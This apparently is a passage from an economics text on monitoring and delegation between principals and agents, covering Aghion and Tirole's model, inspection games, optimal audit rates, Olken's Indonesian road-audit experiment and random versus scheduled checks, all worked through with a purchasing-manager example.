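Below a congruence of about 0.44, the manager is better off monitoring, even though it discourages the officer from searching. If she left him alone he would search hard, but mostly for things she doesn't want. Above that level, she gains more from his initiative than from her control. The figure depends on the costs in the example, and the simple cost curve makes the no-monitoring column look better than it should. Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty takes too much effort to be worth reaching, so in their model even an unmonitored officer would sometimes find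 nothing.

Their result also weakens if the principal gains her knowledge without effort. A manager who has bought the same kind of machine for twenty years may already know the best supplier. If her chance of knowing is at least α, she gains nothing from the officer's initiative and should keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest this as a reason for firms to keep control of the activities they know best from experience.

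### How a principal can tie her own hands

The most direct way to make the promise believable is to give the officer formal authority, so that she cannot overrule him. The two conditions then become (1 − e)B = g′<sub>P</sub>(E) and (1 − βE)b = g′<sub>A</sub>(e). Her knowledge now matters only when he has none, while his matters almost all the time. In general, he searches more and she searches less. In the example, she stops searching, he searches fully, and she gets the 0.8 she could not get by promising.

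Here the manager delegates the decision so that the officer has a reason to gather information, whereas in the argument about bias and variance she delegated it to make use of what he already knew.

Overload has a similar effect when the manager has to keep formal authority. Suppose she takes on a second officer with a separate, identical task, and the cost of monitoring depends on her total attention to both. If she divides her attention equally, she looks into each task with probability 0.125, and each officer's initiative rises to 0.875. Her total payoff is about 1.44, or 0.72 per officer compared with 0.55 when she had only one, before counting the cost of employing the second. If she instead watched one officer closely and ignored the other, her total payoff would be 1.35, still more than twice what she got from one officer.

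Aghion and Tirole prove that a principal with the best number of subordinates is always overloaded. If everyone's behaviour stayed the same, the added burden on her attention from the last subordinate would outweigh what he brings in. She hires him anyway because spreading her attention more thinly encourages all the others.

An overloaded manager can credibly promise not to monitor closely because she has no time to do it. A manager who hired fewer people and promised to spend the spare time playing golf would not be believed, because she would still review a file whenever it was in her interest. The model's cost of monitoring already includes whatever else she could do with her time. By the same logic, anything that makes monitoring easier for her can leave her worse off.

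Other things can also restrain a superior from overruling her subordinates. If she deals with many of them over time, she can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. An urgent decision leaves her little time to investigate. An arrangement that lets her overrule only after the event, at a cost, falls between keeping authority and giving it up. Paying the officer for good results gives him more reason to search and leaves her with less to gain from monitoring. Aghion and Tirole connect this with General Electric in the 1980s. Head office left the mature businesses largely alone under strict financial targets, but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where it was harder to tie pay to performance. The match is suggestive, but head office may also have watched those two businesses closely because more could go wrong in them.

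Monitoring can also affect whether the officer passes on what he already knows. Suppose he has a shortlist that would make the manager's investigation easier. If she has formal authority, he gains from her being informed only when β is larger than e, because her choice brings him βb, while his own search would have brought him b with probability e. In the example, he hands over the list because β is 0.8 and e is 0.5. If her favourite supplier were worth only 0.3 to him, he would withhold the list. An officer with the right to decide would have no such reason to withhold it, at least in the basic model, because he would use her findings only when he had none of his own.

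### When the rules are clear, more checking works

Very little of this applies to an officer who takes bribes. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as when a borrower defaults on purpose, a taxpayer cheats or a manager embezzles. They write that in those models, more effort by the principal to verify performance will "unambiguously induce the agent to behave better".

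The two cases differ in what a check takes away from the agent. If a bribe is worth 10 to the officer and the penalty for getting caught is 50, he takes it only when he thinks the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Checking makes the bribe less attractive and leaves his honest work as rewarding as before. In the supplier model, the officer is doing his job when he proposes his own favourite, so there is no misconduct to deter. When the manager replaces his choice with hers, she removes his reward for searching.

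A purchasing manager has to guard against fraud without discouraging her officer's initiative, and she can often treat the two problems separately. She can compare invoices with deliveries to catch fraud without reopening the officer's choice of supplier. Checking that he followed the rules should not dampen his initiative, but redoing his comparison of suppliers and substituting her own answer probably will.

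Even a manager who judges the substance of proposals can encourage the person who makes them. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows this by changing one feature of the model, so that the principal cannot find a project of her own. The agent comes up with an idea, the principal puts effort into finding out what it is worth to each of them, and whoever holds the right to decide accepts or rejects it. If the principal learns nothing, she accepts, because ideas are good on average.

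Suppose that half of the officer's ideas gain him and his manager 2 each, and the other half lose them 1 each. If the manager accepts everything, an idea is worth 0.5 to the officer on average. If she always investigates and stops the bad ideas, the average rises to 1, so he has twice as much reason to look for ideas. Now suppose the bad ideas still lose her 1 but gain him 1. An idea is then worth 1.5 to him on average if she accepts everything but only 1 if she investigates, so her scrutiny discourages him from looking.

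Orzach and Quist measure alignment by dividing the agent's total expected payoff from the ideas an informed principal would reject by his total expected payoff from the ideas he would reject himself. If the result is positive, the ideas she rejects are on balance bad for him too, and more effort from her raises his effort. In the first example the measure is 1, because they would both reject the same ideas. In the second, the agent would reject nothing, so the measure is undefined, but every idea she rejects would have been good for him. They also find that the principal chooses to delegate only when this motivates the agent, and that delegation would often discourage him where she is most involved.

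Their illustration is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Designers there often described his interventions as motivating. He shared their taste and caught flaws they had missed, so good work was likely to reach the shops intact. If he had overruled them to save money, the same attention to detail would have discouraged them. The story comes from biographies of an unusual man and does not test the model, but it helps show the assumption behind Aghion and Tirole's result, which is that the principal competes with the agent to find the answer. A principal who can only sort good proposals from bad ones, and who mostly agrees with the agent about which is which, makes the agent's effort worth more.

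### Keeping the agent at arm's length

Closer monitoring can also weaken an agent's incentives. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that when information about the agent's performance becomes easier to obtain, the principal may find it harder to commit to the threats that motivate the agent.

Suppose that half of all purchasing officers are able. An able officer gets good results if he works and poor results if he doesn't, while the others get poor results whatever they do. The manager threatens to replace anyone with poor results. If she sees only results, she has good reason to carry out the threat. She expects able officers to work, so she concludes that an officer with poor results is probably not able, and a new recruit has an even chance of being able. Able officers know that she has good reason to replace them if their results are poor, so they work.

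Suppose the employer can easily find out how able the officer is. After a poor year she investigates and learns that he is able but was lazy. She keeps him, because a replacement might be useless. Her investigation is accurate and her decision is sensible, but the officer expects both, so he no longer fears dismissal after a poor year, which was his only reason to work. He would have worked harder for an employer who judged him by results and refused to hear explanations.

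Like the argument about initiative, this one assumes that the manager cannot commit in advance. If she could bind herself to dismiss the officer after a poor year whatever she learned, extra information would do no harm. The argument also assumes that the only penalty is dismissal, which hurts her too. If she could cut a lazy officer's bonus instead, she would keep his ability, and knowing that he was lazy would help. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer 2009), a later paper, finds that reducing the flow of information can also give an agent stronger incentives to reveal what he privately knows, so discouraging laziness is not the only reason to keep a distance.

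More information can make a principal too harsh as well as too soft. Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . .Worse Productivity?*, studies a principal who monitors in private and whose reports nobody else can verify. The agent's pay and prospects depend on what she chooses to report, so he has to trust her not to punish him unfairly. If her information responds strongly to his effort but is too imprecise to show reliably whether he worked, she cannot commit to going easy on him. Adding such information to a monitoring system that works well can reduce the agent's effort to zero, even under the best available contract. She can do better by monitoring less often and judging his performance over a longer period, even though she then learns strictly less.

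### Do people react this way?

These models concern agents who calculate, but real employees may also take offence at being controlled. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), the best-known experiment on the subject, tested for this by pairing people in a laboratory. In each pair, the agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The principal could either let the agent choose freely how many points to give up or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the group. Each point the agent gave up was worth two to the principal. Agents said how many they would give in either case before learning the principal's choice.

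A selfish agent gives only the minimum if the principal requires one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always require a minimum. Most principals did not, and the agents' choices largely showed that they were right.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum | Principals who left the agent free |
|---|---|---|---|
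| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 74% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

Imposing the lowest minimum cut the average contribution by half. With a minimum of 20 points, the loss almost disappeared because the rule forced people who would have given little to contribute substantially. Agents also gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal chose it. This suggests that they were reacting more to what they inferred about her opinion of them than to the limit itself.

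In 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner reported four repetitions of the treatments with the two lower minimums. Some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but the hidden costs were mostly small, and the results largely conflicted with those of the original experiment. The reaction therefore seems to exist, but its size varies a good deal between groups, so a principal should not assume that she will lose half of her agents' goodwill whenever she sets a rule.

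A required minimum can raise or lower agents' average contribution. Suppose a quarter of agents would give nothing if left free and the rest would give 30 points. A minimum of 10 gains 10 points from each selfish agent, or 2.5 per agent overall. The average still rises as long as the other agents respond by cutting their contributions by less than about 3.3 points each. Control is therefore more likely to help when selfish agents are common, when the minimum is high, and when the other agents don't resent it.

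The experiment does not test Aghion and Tirole's model, because its agents had nothing to find out and its principals could not replace their choices. The principals also did no checking. They only set a minimum for a contribution they would have seen anyway, so the result is better evidence of what control signals to agents than of what inspection does. The Punjab experiment is more relevant to initiative, because officers there paid lower prices when the monitors lost some of their power. But they may have done so either because they searched harder once their choices were more likely to stand, or because they avoided the delays.

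For their study of ordinary policing, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more if they recorded more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some. The company guarded against this by calling back some of the supposed donors and reporting false pledges to the employee's supervisor.

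The researchers varied how many of these false pledges the company reported back. Employees saw their chance of being caught fall, while head office kept making enough calls of its own to measure actual cheating. Neither the employees nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. Head office's calls solve a problem that makes most workplace data hard to interpret: a firm that checks less usually also sees less of what its employees do.

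Many employees behaved as the economic model of a "rational cheater" predicts, recording more false pledges when they were less likely to be caught. Many others did not change their behavior. Employees who felt that the company treated them well in general were less inclined to take advantage of it.

In theory, checking should help in this setting, because a false pledge is clearly wrong and a call to the donor doesn't replace any of the employee's honest work. Given the results, though, a manager who cuts checks across the board saves money on the employees who would have behaved anyway and loses it on the others, and she may not know in advance who will cheat. If she keeps enough checks to deter the cheats but does it in a way that makes all the employees feel badly treated, more of them may cheat when they can.

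## What share of decisions has to be checked?

A manager can deter her purchasing officer from taking bribes without checking every file. She has to check often enough that he would expect to lose more than he gains by taking one. The share she must check therefore depends on how much a bribe would bring him and how much he would lose if caught.

Suppose a supplier offers him a bribe worth g for placing an overpriced order. The manager checks a share q of his orders at random, and a check always exposes the bribe. If she catches him, he has to give up the bribe and also loses F, which might be a fine, a bonus or his job. On average, the bribe is worth

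(1 − q)g − qF

to him. This falls to zero when

q = g/(g + F).

With g = 1 and F = 19, checking 5% of orders is enough. If he places 1,000 orders and a check costs 2, deterring him costs 100, while full review costs 2,000. (In the earlier example of a bribe worth 10 and a penalty of 50, the officer kept the bribe even when caught, which is why it took a 20% chance of being caught to stop him. If he has to hand it back, 16.7% is enough.)

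The formula doesn't include the harm a corrupt order does to the company or the cost of a check. These two amounts only determine whether deterrence is worth paying for. Checking 5% of orders costs the manager 0.10 per order, so it is worthwhile if corruption would otherwise cost her more than 0.10 per order on average.

Real checks miss some bribes. If a check exposes a bribe only with probability d, the officer's chance of being caught is qd, and the share of orders she must check rises to g/[d(g + F)]. If checks work half the time, she has to check 10% of orders instead of 5%. If they work less than 5% of the time, even checking every order will not deter him. She can therefore check fewer orders more thoroughly, and spending twice as long on each file is worthwhile if it more than doubles the chance of finding a bribe.

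| Gain from misconduct (g) | Loss if caught (F) | Share to check if every check works | Share to check if half of them work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 19 | 21% | 42% |
| 40 | 19 | 68% | No share is enough |

The calculation also assumes that the officer pays F for every corrupt order she finds, but he can lose his job only once. Suppose she checks 5% of the month's orders on the last day, dismisses him if she finds a bribe, and recovers only the bribes she finds. Taking one bribe still gains him nothing on average, but taking twenty gains him about 6.8, because he keeps 19 of them on average and has a 64% chance of losing his job, which costs him 19. She can prevent this by checking the rest of his orders as soon as one turns out to be corrupt. If she then recovers all the bribes, taking twenty loses him about 5 on average.

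### Rare checks and heavy penalties

If a heavier penalty allows fewer checks, the penalty should, it seems, be as heavy as possible. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) works this out for the police and the courts. Offenders who are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, respond to the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Halving the chance and doubling the punishment therefore leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on detection. As a result, the total loss to society is smallest when convictions are extremely rare and punishments extremely severe. More police and judges are an obvious expense, while a longer sentence seems to cost nothing. Becker thought this could explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them harshly.

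For the purchasing officer, raising F from 19 to 99 lowers the share to check from 5% to 1% and the cost of checking 1,000 orders from 100 to 20, a saving of 80. Raising F again to 999 lowers the cost to 2, which saves only 18 more despite the far harsher penalty. Moderate penalties therefore give an employer most of the savings available under Becker's argument.

Penalties are also limited by what the agent has to lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, so fines deter too little when the harm is greater than his wealth. An employer can usually do no worse than dismiss someone, which makes F roughly how much more the job is worth to him than his next best option. An officer who could find an equally good job within a week has little to lose. The manager could raise F by paying him more than other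 employers would, but she would pay the extra every month, whether or not anyone offered him a bribe. With F fixed at 19, she needs to check 5% of orders that could bring him a bribe of 1 and 68% of orders that could bring him 40. This is a reason to review nearly all very large orders even when a small sample is enough for the rest.

### Punishing the innocent

Checks can also go wrong in the other direction and condemn an honest officer. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the condition for an offence when both kinds of error are possible. Let εA be the chance that a check clears a guilty person and εC the chance that it condemns an innocent one. If offenders keep what they gained, a person offends when

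g > (1 − εA − εC)qF.

Clearing the guilty and condemning the innocent both weaken deterrence. The first reduces the expected punishment for misconduct, and the second makes honesty less rewarding because an honest person may be punished anyway. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that these effects, otherwise equal, differ when people dislike risk.

Suppose each kind of error happens in 10% of checks, and the officer has to hand back any bribe the manager finds. With g = 1 and F = 19, the manager now has to check 6.2% of orders, or 62 in every 1,000. If the officer is honest, she will wrongly find him guilty in about six of those checks. The penalties will cost him 118, almost as much as the 124 she spends on checking. He will want higher pay in return, or he will leave. He may also protect himself by collecting ten quotes even for small purchases, such as a box of pens. Polinsky and Shavell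 mention both reactions, noting that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities and that fear of them leads to excessive precautions.

Becker's remedy does not help here. If the manager raises F to 199, she can cut her checks to 0.62% of orders. The honest officer is then wrongly penalized about once in 1,600 orders instead of once in 160, but each penalty is more than ten times as heavy. His expected loss is therefore slightly higher, at 124 per 1,000 orders. An officer who dislikes risk will also find a rare, heavy penalty much worse than a series of small fines.

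Economists disagree about whether risk aversion strengthens the case for rare, heavy penalties. In Becker's model it does, because risk-averse people fear a small chance of severe punishment more than its average severity would suggest, so they commit fewer offences. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that it weakens the case, because they count the burden of risk on offenders as a loss to society. In their model, some offenders gain more than others lose, so deterring all of them would be wasteful, and those who do offend bear the risk of an enormous fine. An employer who wants no bribes at all has little reason to count that burden on bribe-takers. Risk aversion matters to her mainly because mistaken checks put honest employees at risk of punishment, and she needs them to be willing to work for her.

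Imposing the maximum penalty for every offense also leaves no way to punish the worst acts more heavily. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping alone brings the maximum sentence, the law gives him no further reason to spare the victim. Likewise, an officer who would lose his job for accepting a free lunch might as well take a large bribe. Polinsky and Shavell find that when one check can uncover many kinds of misconduct, penalties should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for serious cases.

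Becker saw that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is too severe. Similarly, a manager who has threatened to dismiss anyone who pads a taxi receipt may overlook it when a good officer does it, and the threat no longer deters an officer who expects this. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If they do, his model no longer supports convicting very few offenders and punishing them as severely as possible.

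### What happens when the principal cannot commit

The 5% rule works only if the manager can commit to it. Once every check comes back clean, she will be tempted to stop.

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Let c again be the cost of a check, and let h now be what the manager saves by catching one corrupt order. If the officer never took bribes, the manager would stop checking, and he would then take every bribe. She would respond by checking every order, and he would stop. No fixed choice by either of them can last, so in equilibrium both act unpredictably.

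The manager is willing to check some orders and skip others only if checking and skipping cost her the same on average. If the officer takes a bribe on a share m of his orders, a check costs her c and saves her mh, so

m = c/h.

The officer will take some bribes and refuse others only if a bribe is worth nothing to him on average, which again requires q = g/(g + F). Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If a check costs 2 and a corrupt order costs the company 100, the officer takes bribes on 2% of orders and the manager checks 5%. The 2% equals the break-even error rate for honest mistakes, because the officer cheats just often enough to leave the manager indifferent about checking.

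A heavier penalty now reduces checking but not misconduct. Raising F from 19 to 99 cuts the checking rate to 1%, but the officer still takes bribes on 2% of orders because neither c nor h has changed. If the manager receives the fine herself, catching him becomes more valuable to her and misconduct falls. A bonus for honesty increases misconduct. If she has to pay the officer 10 whenever a check finds that he has behaved, checking an honest order costs her 12 instead of 2, so checking is worthwhile only if misconduct is more common. In the new equilibrium, she checks 3.3% of orders and he takes bribes on 11%. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) describe the standard prediction that fines deter misconduct and bonuses for compliance encourage it. In their laboratory experiment, fines did deter misconduct.

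If the manager can't commit to a checking rate in advance, sampling costs her as much as checking every order. Per order, she spends 0.10 on checks and loses 1.90 to the bribes she misses, for a total of 2. If she could commit to checking slightly more than 5% of orders, which is about as often as she checks without commitment, the officer would take no bribes and her total cost would fall to about 0.10.

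Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, found the same pattern in a longer game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. One application is the theft of nuclear material, where the last theft may complete a bomb. The best random schedule is the same whether or not the inspector can commit to it. But if the inspector commits, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain, rather than breaking them some of the time, and the inspector is better off. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, call an inspector who commits in this way a leader.

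A manager can make such a promise believable by giving up control over whether to check. She can sign a contract with an outside auditor for a fixed number of checks a month, or pick the orders to check by lottery while the officer watches. An internal audit department with its own budget has a similar effect, because it can use the money only for checks. These arrangements look wasteful while everyone behaves, but if a firm abolishes them for that reason, the misconduct they were preventing may follow.

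### Checking only when the agent reports bad news

So far, every order has looked the same to the manager before she checks it. Often the agent reports something first, and the principal can use the report to decide whether to check. In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied a lender who cannot see how much a borrower's project has earned unless she pays to verify it, a problem known as costly state verification. Under his assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender does not check if he pays it. If he says he cannot, she pays for a check and takes whatever the project has earned.

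All reports that the lender does not check must lead to the same fixed payment, because otherwise the borrower would always make the unchecked report with the lowest payment. When the lender does check, she takes everything the borrower has, up to that amount. Recovering more in bad years lets her charge less in good ones, and a smaller debt means fewer defaults and fewer checks.

Suppose a project is equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 200, and verifying its earnings costs 20. A lender who advances 32 breaks even if the borrower owes 40. She verifies the earnings only when he defaults, which happens in 20% of cases, so she spends 4 on verification on average. If she took a percentage of the earnings instead, she would have to verify them every time, at a cost of 20.

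Townsend's contract assumes that both sides are risk neutral, that the lender always or never checks a given report, and that she can commit to these checks. Commitment is as hard here as in the inspection game, because if borrowers default only when they have to, the lender knows that a defaulting borrower is telling the truth and would rather skip the check and save the 20.

The rule of checking every default is a special case of the deterrence formula. A borrower who has earned exactly 40 and claims to have earned nothing gains 40 if the lender believes him. If she checks, he pays the 40 he owed anyway and has nothing else for her to take. F is therefore zero, and she must check g/(g + 0), or 100%, of such claims. If a borrower caught lying also loses future business worth 160 to him, the lender needs to check only 40/(40 + 160), or 20%, of borrowers who claim to have earned nothing, and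 a smaller share of those who admit to earning something. She then checks about 2% of all loans instead of 20%.

Mookherjee and Png made the general case for random audits in 1989. They again assumed commitment, let the principal audit any report with any probability, and assumed that the agent dislikes risk. In their setting, the best policy audits reports at random and never with certainty. It also leaves the agent better off when an audit confirms his report than when no one audits him, and he would lose this reward if an audit caught him lying. If the principal always audited a given report, a liar would be certain to lose the reward. Honesty would then be strictly better for him, so she could skip a few audits without making it worthwhile to lie.

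In the inspection game, the same kind of reward raised misconduct from 2% to 11%. The results differ because a principal who is committed to an audit rate needs fewer audits if she offers the reward, while one who decides each time whether to audit will avoid audits because she might have to pay it. A firm considering rewards for clean audits should therefore first make sure that the person who pays them does not also decide how many audits to carry out.

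### How much evidence to gather in one check

Once the manager has chosen how many decisions to check, she must still choose how long to spend on each one. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) studies this choice for a principal who wants a certain level of effort from an agent but cannot see it. She can watch a stream of noisy evidence about his effort for as long as she likes, at a constant cost per unit of time. In the manager's case, the evidence might be the officer's files, which she reads one after another.

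As she reads, she keeps a score equal to the evidence so far minus what an officer working at the required level would have produced by then. If he works as required, the score drifts around zero by chance. If he slacks, it tends to fall. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that she should keep reading until the score reaches either an upper or a lower threshold. She pays him the basic wage in either case, and adds a bonus if the score reaches the upper threshold.

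Suppose the score is scaled so that its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, and the thresholds are 3 and −1. An officer who works as required then gets the bonus in a quarter of checks, and a check lasts 3 units of time on average. Some checks end almost at once, while others last much longer because the score rises and falls without reaching either threshold.

The proof treats the choice of when to stop as a choice of how to spread the final score around zero. For any spread that averages zero, some stopping rule can produce it, and the least evidence needed to do so equals the spread's variance. For each spread, the principal must also find the cheapest wages that would make the agent work. The spread with the lowest total cost has only two points, which is why the pay has only two levels. If she decided in advance to read exactly 20 files, the score could end up almost anywhere, and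 the best contract would pay a different wage for nearly every result.

This may help explain why single bonuses are so common. Standard models of pay usually produce complicated wage schedules that depend on fine details of the evidence. Here the principal chooses what evidence to collect, and the resulting contract is simple. Dismissal works similarly when pay hardly varies with performance but the agent loses his job after a bad enough review.

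The result requires the agent to be sufficiently risk-averse and to have a guaranteed minimum wage, so that the principal cannot threaten him with an unlimited loss. If he is less risk-averse, she can offer him a very large bonus with a very small probability and do almost as well as if she could see his effort directly. This resembles Becker's rare, heavy penalty, but with a reward instead of a punishment. The principal must also commit to the whole plan. In equilibrium she already knows that the agent has worked as required, so she learns nothing new from the evidence and gathers it only because he would slack if she did not.

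### What a sample can measure

The manager can also use random checks to estimate how often things go wrong, including honest mistakes that no penalty would prevent. Suppose she checks 300 orders at random and finds no faults. If 1% of all orders were faulty, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so she can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n random checks find no faults, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A single fault among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

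She needs 149 checks with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, the level at which full review becomes worthwhile. If she made only the 50 checks that were enough to deter bribes among 1,000 orders, and found no errors, she could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 6%, so she still wouldn't know whether to check everything.

Measuring an error rate takes a certain number of checks, whereas deterring misconduct requires checking a certain share of decisions. Three hundred clean checks support almost the same conclusion about the officer's error rate whether he places 10,000 orders or a million. But if only 300 of a million orders are checked, he has a 0.03% chance of being caught each time he takes a bribe. Larger organisations can therefore measure error rates by checking a very small fraction of their decisions, though so small a fraction won't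 deter misconduct unless the penalties are severe.

A clean sample is weaker evidence if the checks miss faults. If they catch only half of the faults, 300 clean checks put the fault rate below about 2%, not 1%. The manager must also choose the orders at random, since those she picks because they look suspicious will probably contain more faults than the rest. Sampling is impractical for ruling out very rare disasters, because she would need about 30,000 clean checks to show that something happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders.

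The sample also measures how the officer behaves while she is checking him. If 50 random checks a month keep him honest, they will find nothing wrong, and she may wrongly conclude that she doesn't need them. The fundraising company in the experiment by Nagin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring cheating separately from the reports that deterred it.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

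*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known field test of more frequent auditing, which covered 608 Indonesian villages about to build gravel roads with government money. Before work began, a randomly chosen group of villages were told that the government audit agency would certainly audit their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting. Criminal charges were possible but rare, so the main threats were public shame, having to return the money, and losing future projects.

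To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, and compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported spending. Some material is always lost during construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure this loss.

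Missing spending on roads was 27.7% of the reported amount where the chance of an audit was 4%, and 19.2% where an audit was certain. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30% of the original level. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because, for the roads alone, it shrinks to 4.8 points and is no longer statistically significant when he compares villages only within the groups used for the random draw. It stays near 9 points in all his comparisons if he includes related works such as culverts and retaining walls. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* describes the reduction as more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

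The reduction came from the threat of an audit. In most villages, the engineers measured the roads before the final audit, and theft fell just as much there as in villages that had also been audited during construction. Olken had used those early audits, in one village per subdistrict, to show that the promised audits would happen, so the villages could believe in them, unlike the officer in the inspection game.

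The experiment compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%, so it cannot show where the threshold lies or whether auditing a third of the villages would have achieved most of the effect. It does show that auditing every village is not enough if audits rarely lead to punishment. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or an improper tender, that did not prove theft. In the deterrence formula, q was 100% but d was low. F also seems to have mattered. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%.

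He also tried to get villagers to do more of the monitoring themselves by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In some villages, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on the experiment, reports that villagers' participation greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was due and had no effect where one was. If so, people may watch less carefully once they know that an auditor is coming, and official audits partly replace work that villagers would otherwise have done for free.

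Some officials may also have found another way to profit. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. People with many other social ties in the village did not benefit in the same way, though they should have been just as trustworthy, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs. This suggests that officials worried about an audit were not simply hiring people they trusted to work hard, but Olken calls the evidence "by no means definitive". If officials were favouring their families, the fall in missing spending overstates what the villages gained, because part of what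 officials no longer took in sand and gravel went to their relatives as wages.

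## Should checks be random, scheduled or aimed at suspicious cases?

A manager who can make only a fixed number of checks has to decide how to allocate them. She could review the purchasing officer's work on the first Monday of every quarter, turn up on days he cannot predict, or check only the orders that look odd.

Timing made no difference in the bribe calculation, because each order was a separate temptation. Timing does matter if the agent's work has lasting effects. If the officer neglects the stock records in March, they may still be wrong in June, so the prospect of a check in June can discourage neglect in March.

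### Random checks for effort, scheduled checks for information

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies an agent whose work lasts in this way. Suppose the officer's stock records are either in order or not. Occasionally an event such as a large delivery can change their condition, and they are more likely to be in order afterwards if he is working hard. A check shows everyone whether the records are in order. The manager uses no fines or bonuses, but the officer cares about his reputation, which is his colleagues' belief that the records are in order. The manager wants him to work hard at all times and commits to a plan of checks.

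Work he does today benefits him only if the records are still in order at the next check. Let r be the rate at which he discounts the future and λ the rate at which disruptive events arrive. If the next check is a time t away, today's work keeps a fraction e^(−(r+λ)t) of its value, because he is impatient and because a later event may undo it. Varas and colleagues show that he always works hard if and only if the expected value of this fraction never falls below

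q = k(r + λ)/λ,

where k is his cost of effort relative to the value of a perfect reputation.

Suppose r is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.9 and k is 0.45, so that q is 0.5. If the manager announces the dates of her checks, they can be at most 8.3 months apart, because e^(−t) falls to 0.5 after 0.69 years. If she instead checks at random with the same chance every day, one check a year on average is enough, which is almost a third fewer.

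Scheduled checks cost more than random ones because the officer's incentive to work varies between checks. It is barely strong enough the day after a check and twice as strong as necessary the day before the next one. Random checks at a constant rate keep it just strong enough at all times.

Scheduled checks are better, however, if he would work hard anyway and she only wants to know how far she can rely on the records. If hard work keeps them in order 80% of the time in the long run, then a month after a good result she can still be 99% sure of them, and she would learn almost nothing from a second check. After a year she can be only 88% sure. Because her uncertainty grows in a predictable way, there is a best moment to check again, and a random date would usually miss it. The best wait can also depend on the last result. Varas and colleagues mention that from 2009 British inspectors visited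 inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five.

A manager who wants both effort and information should either schedule her checks or combine a quiet period with random ones. Under the second plan, she leaves the officer alone for a fixed time after each check. When that time ends, she checks with some probability, and if she doesn't, she then checks at random at a constant rate. Under each plan in the table, she checks just enough to keep the officer in the example working.

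| Quiet period | Chance of a check when it ends | Average wait between checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.0 months |
| 3 months | 28% | 11.6 months |
| 6 months | 65% | 10.2 months |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 8.3 months |

A short quiet period costs her little. She avoids checks that would teach her nothing and makes only slightly more of them overall.

Random checks become more attractive the more the agent dislikes effort. If the manager values the information that checks provide, random checks also become more attractive as checks become more expensive. When checks are cheap, the manager makes so many for her own information that the agent works hard anyway.

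The economist Edward Lazear had concluded the opposite about expensive checks in 2006, that they should be predictable. He wanted as much compliance as possible from a limited budget, whereas Varas and colleagues require full effort at all times. Suppose it takes at least a 5% chance of a check to deter a bribe, and the manager can afford only 20 checks for 1,000 orders. If she spreads them over all the orders, each has a 2% chance of being checked, which deters nothing. If she announces that all 20 will fall on a particular 400 orders, each of those has a 5% chance, and they will be free of bribes.

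Practice fits the theory fairly well. American restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced because a kitchen could clean up before a scheduled visit, while aircraft get certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Varas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which firms that received random workplace safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected firms. This is evidence that inspections help, but it doesn't show that random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

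### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

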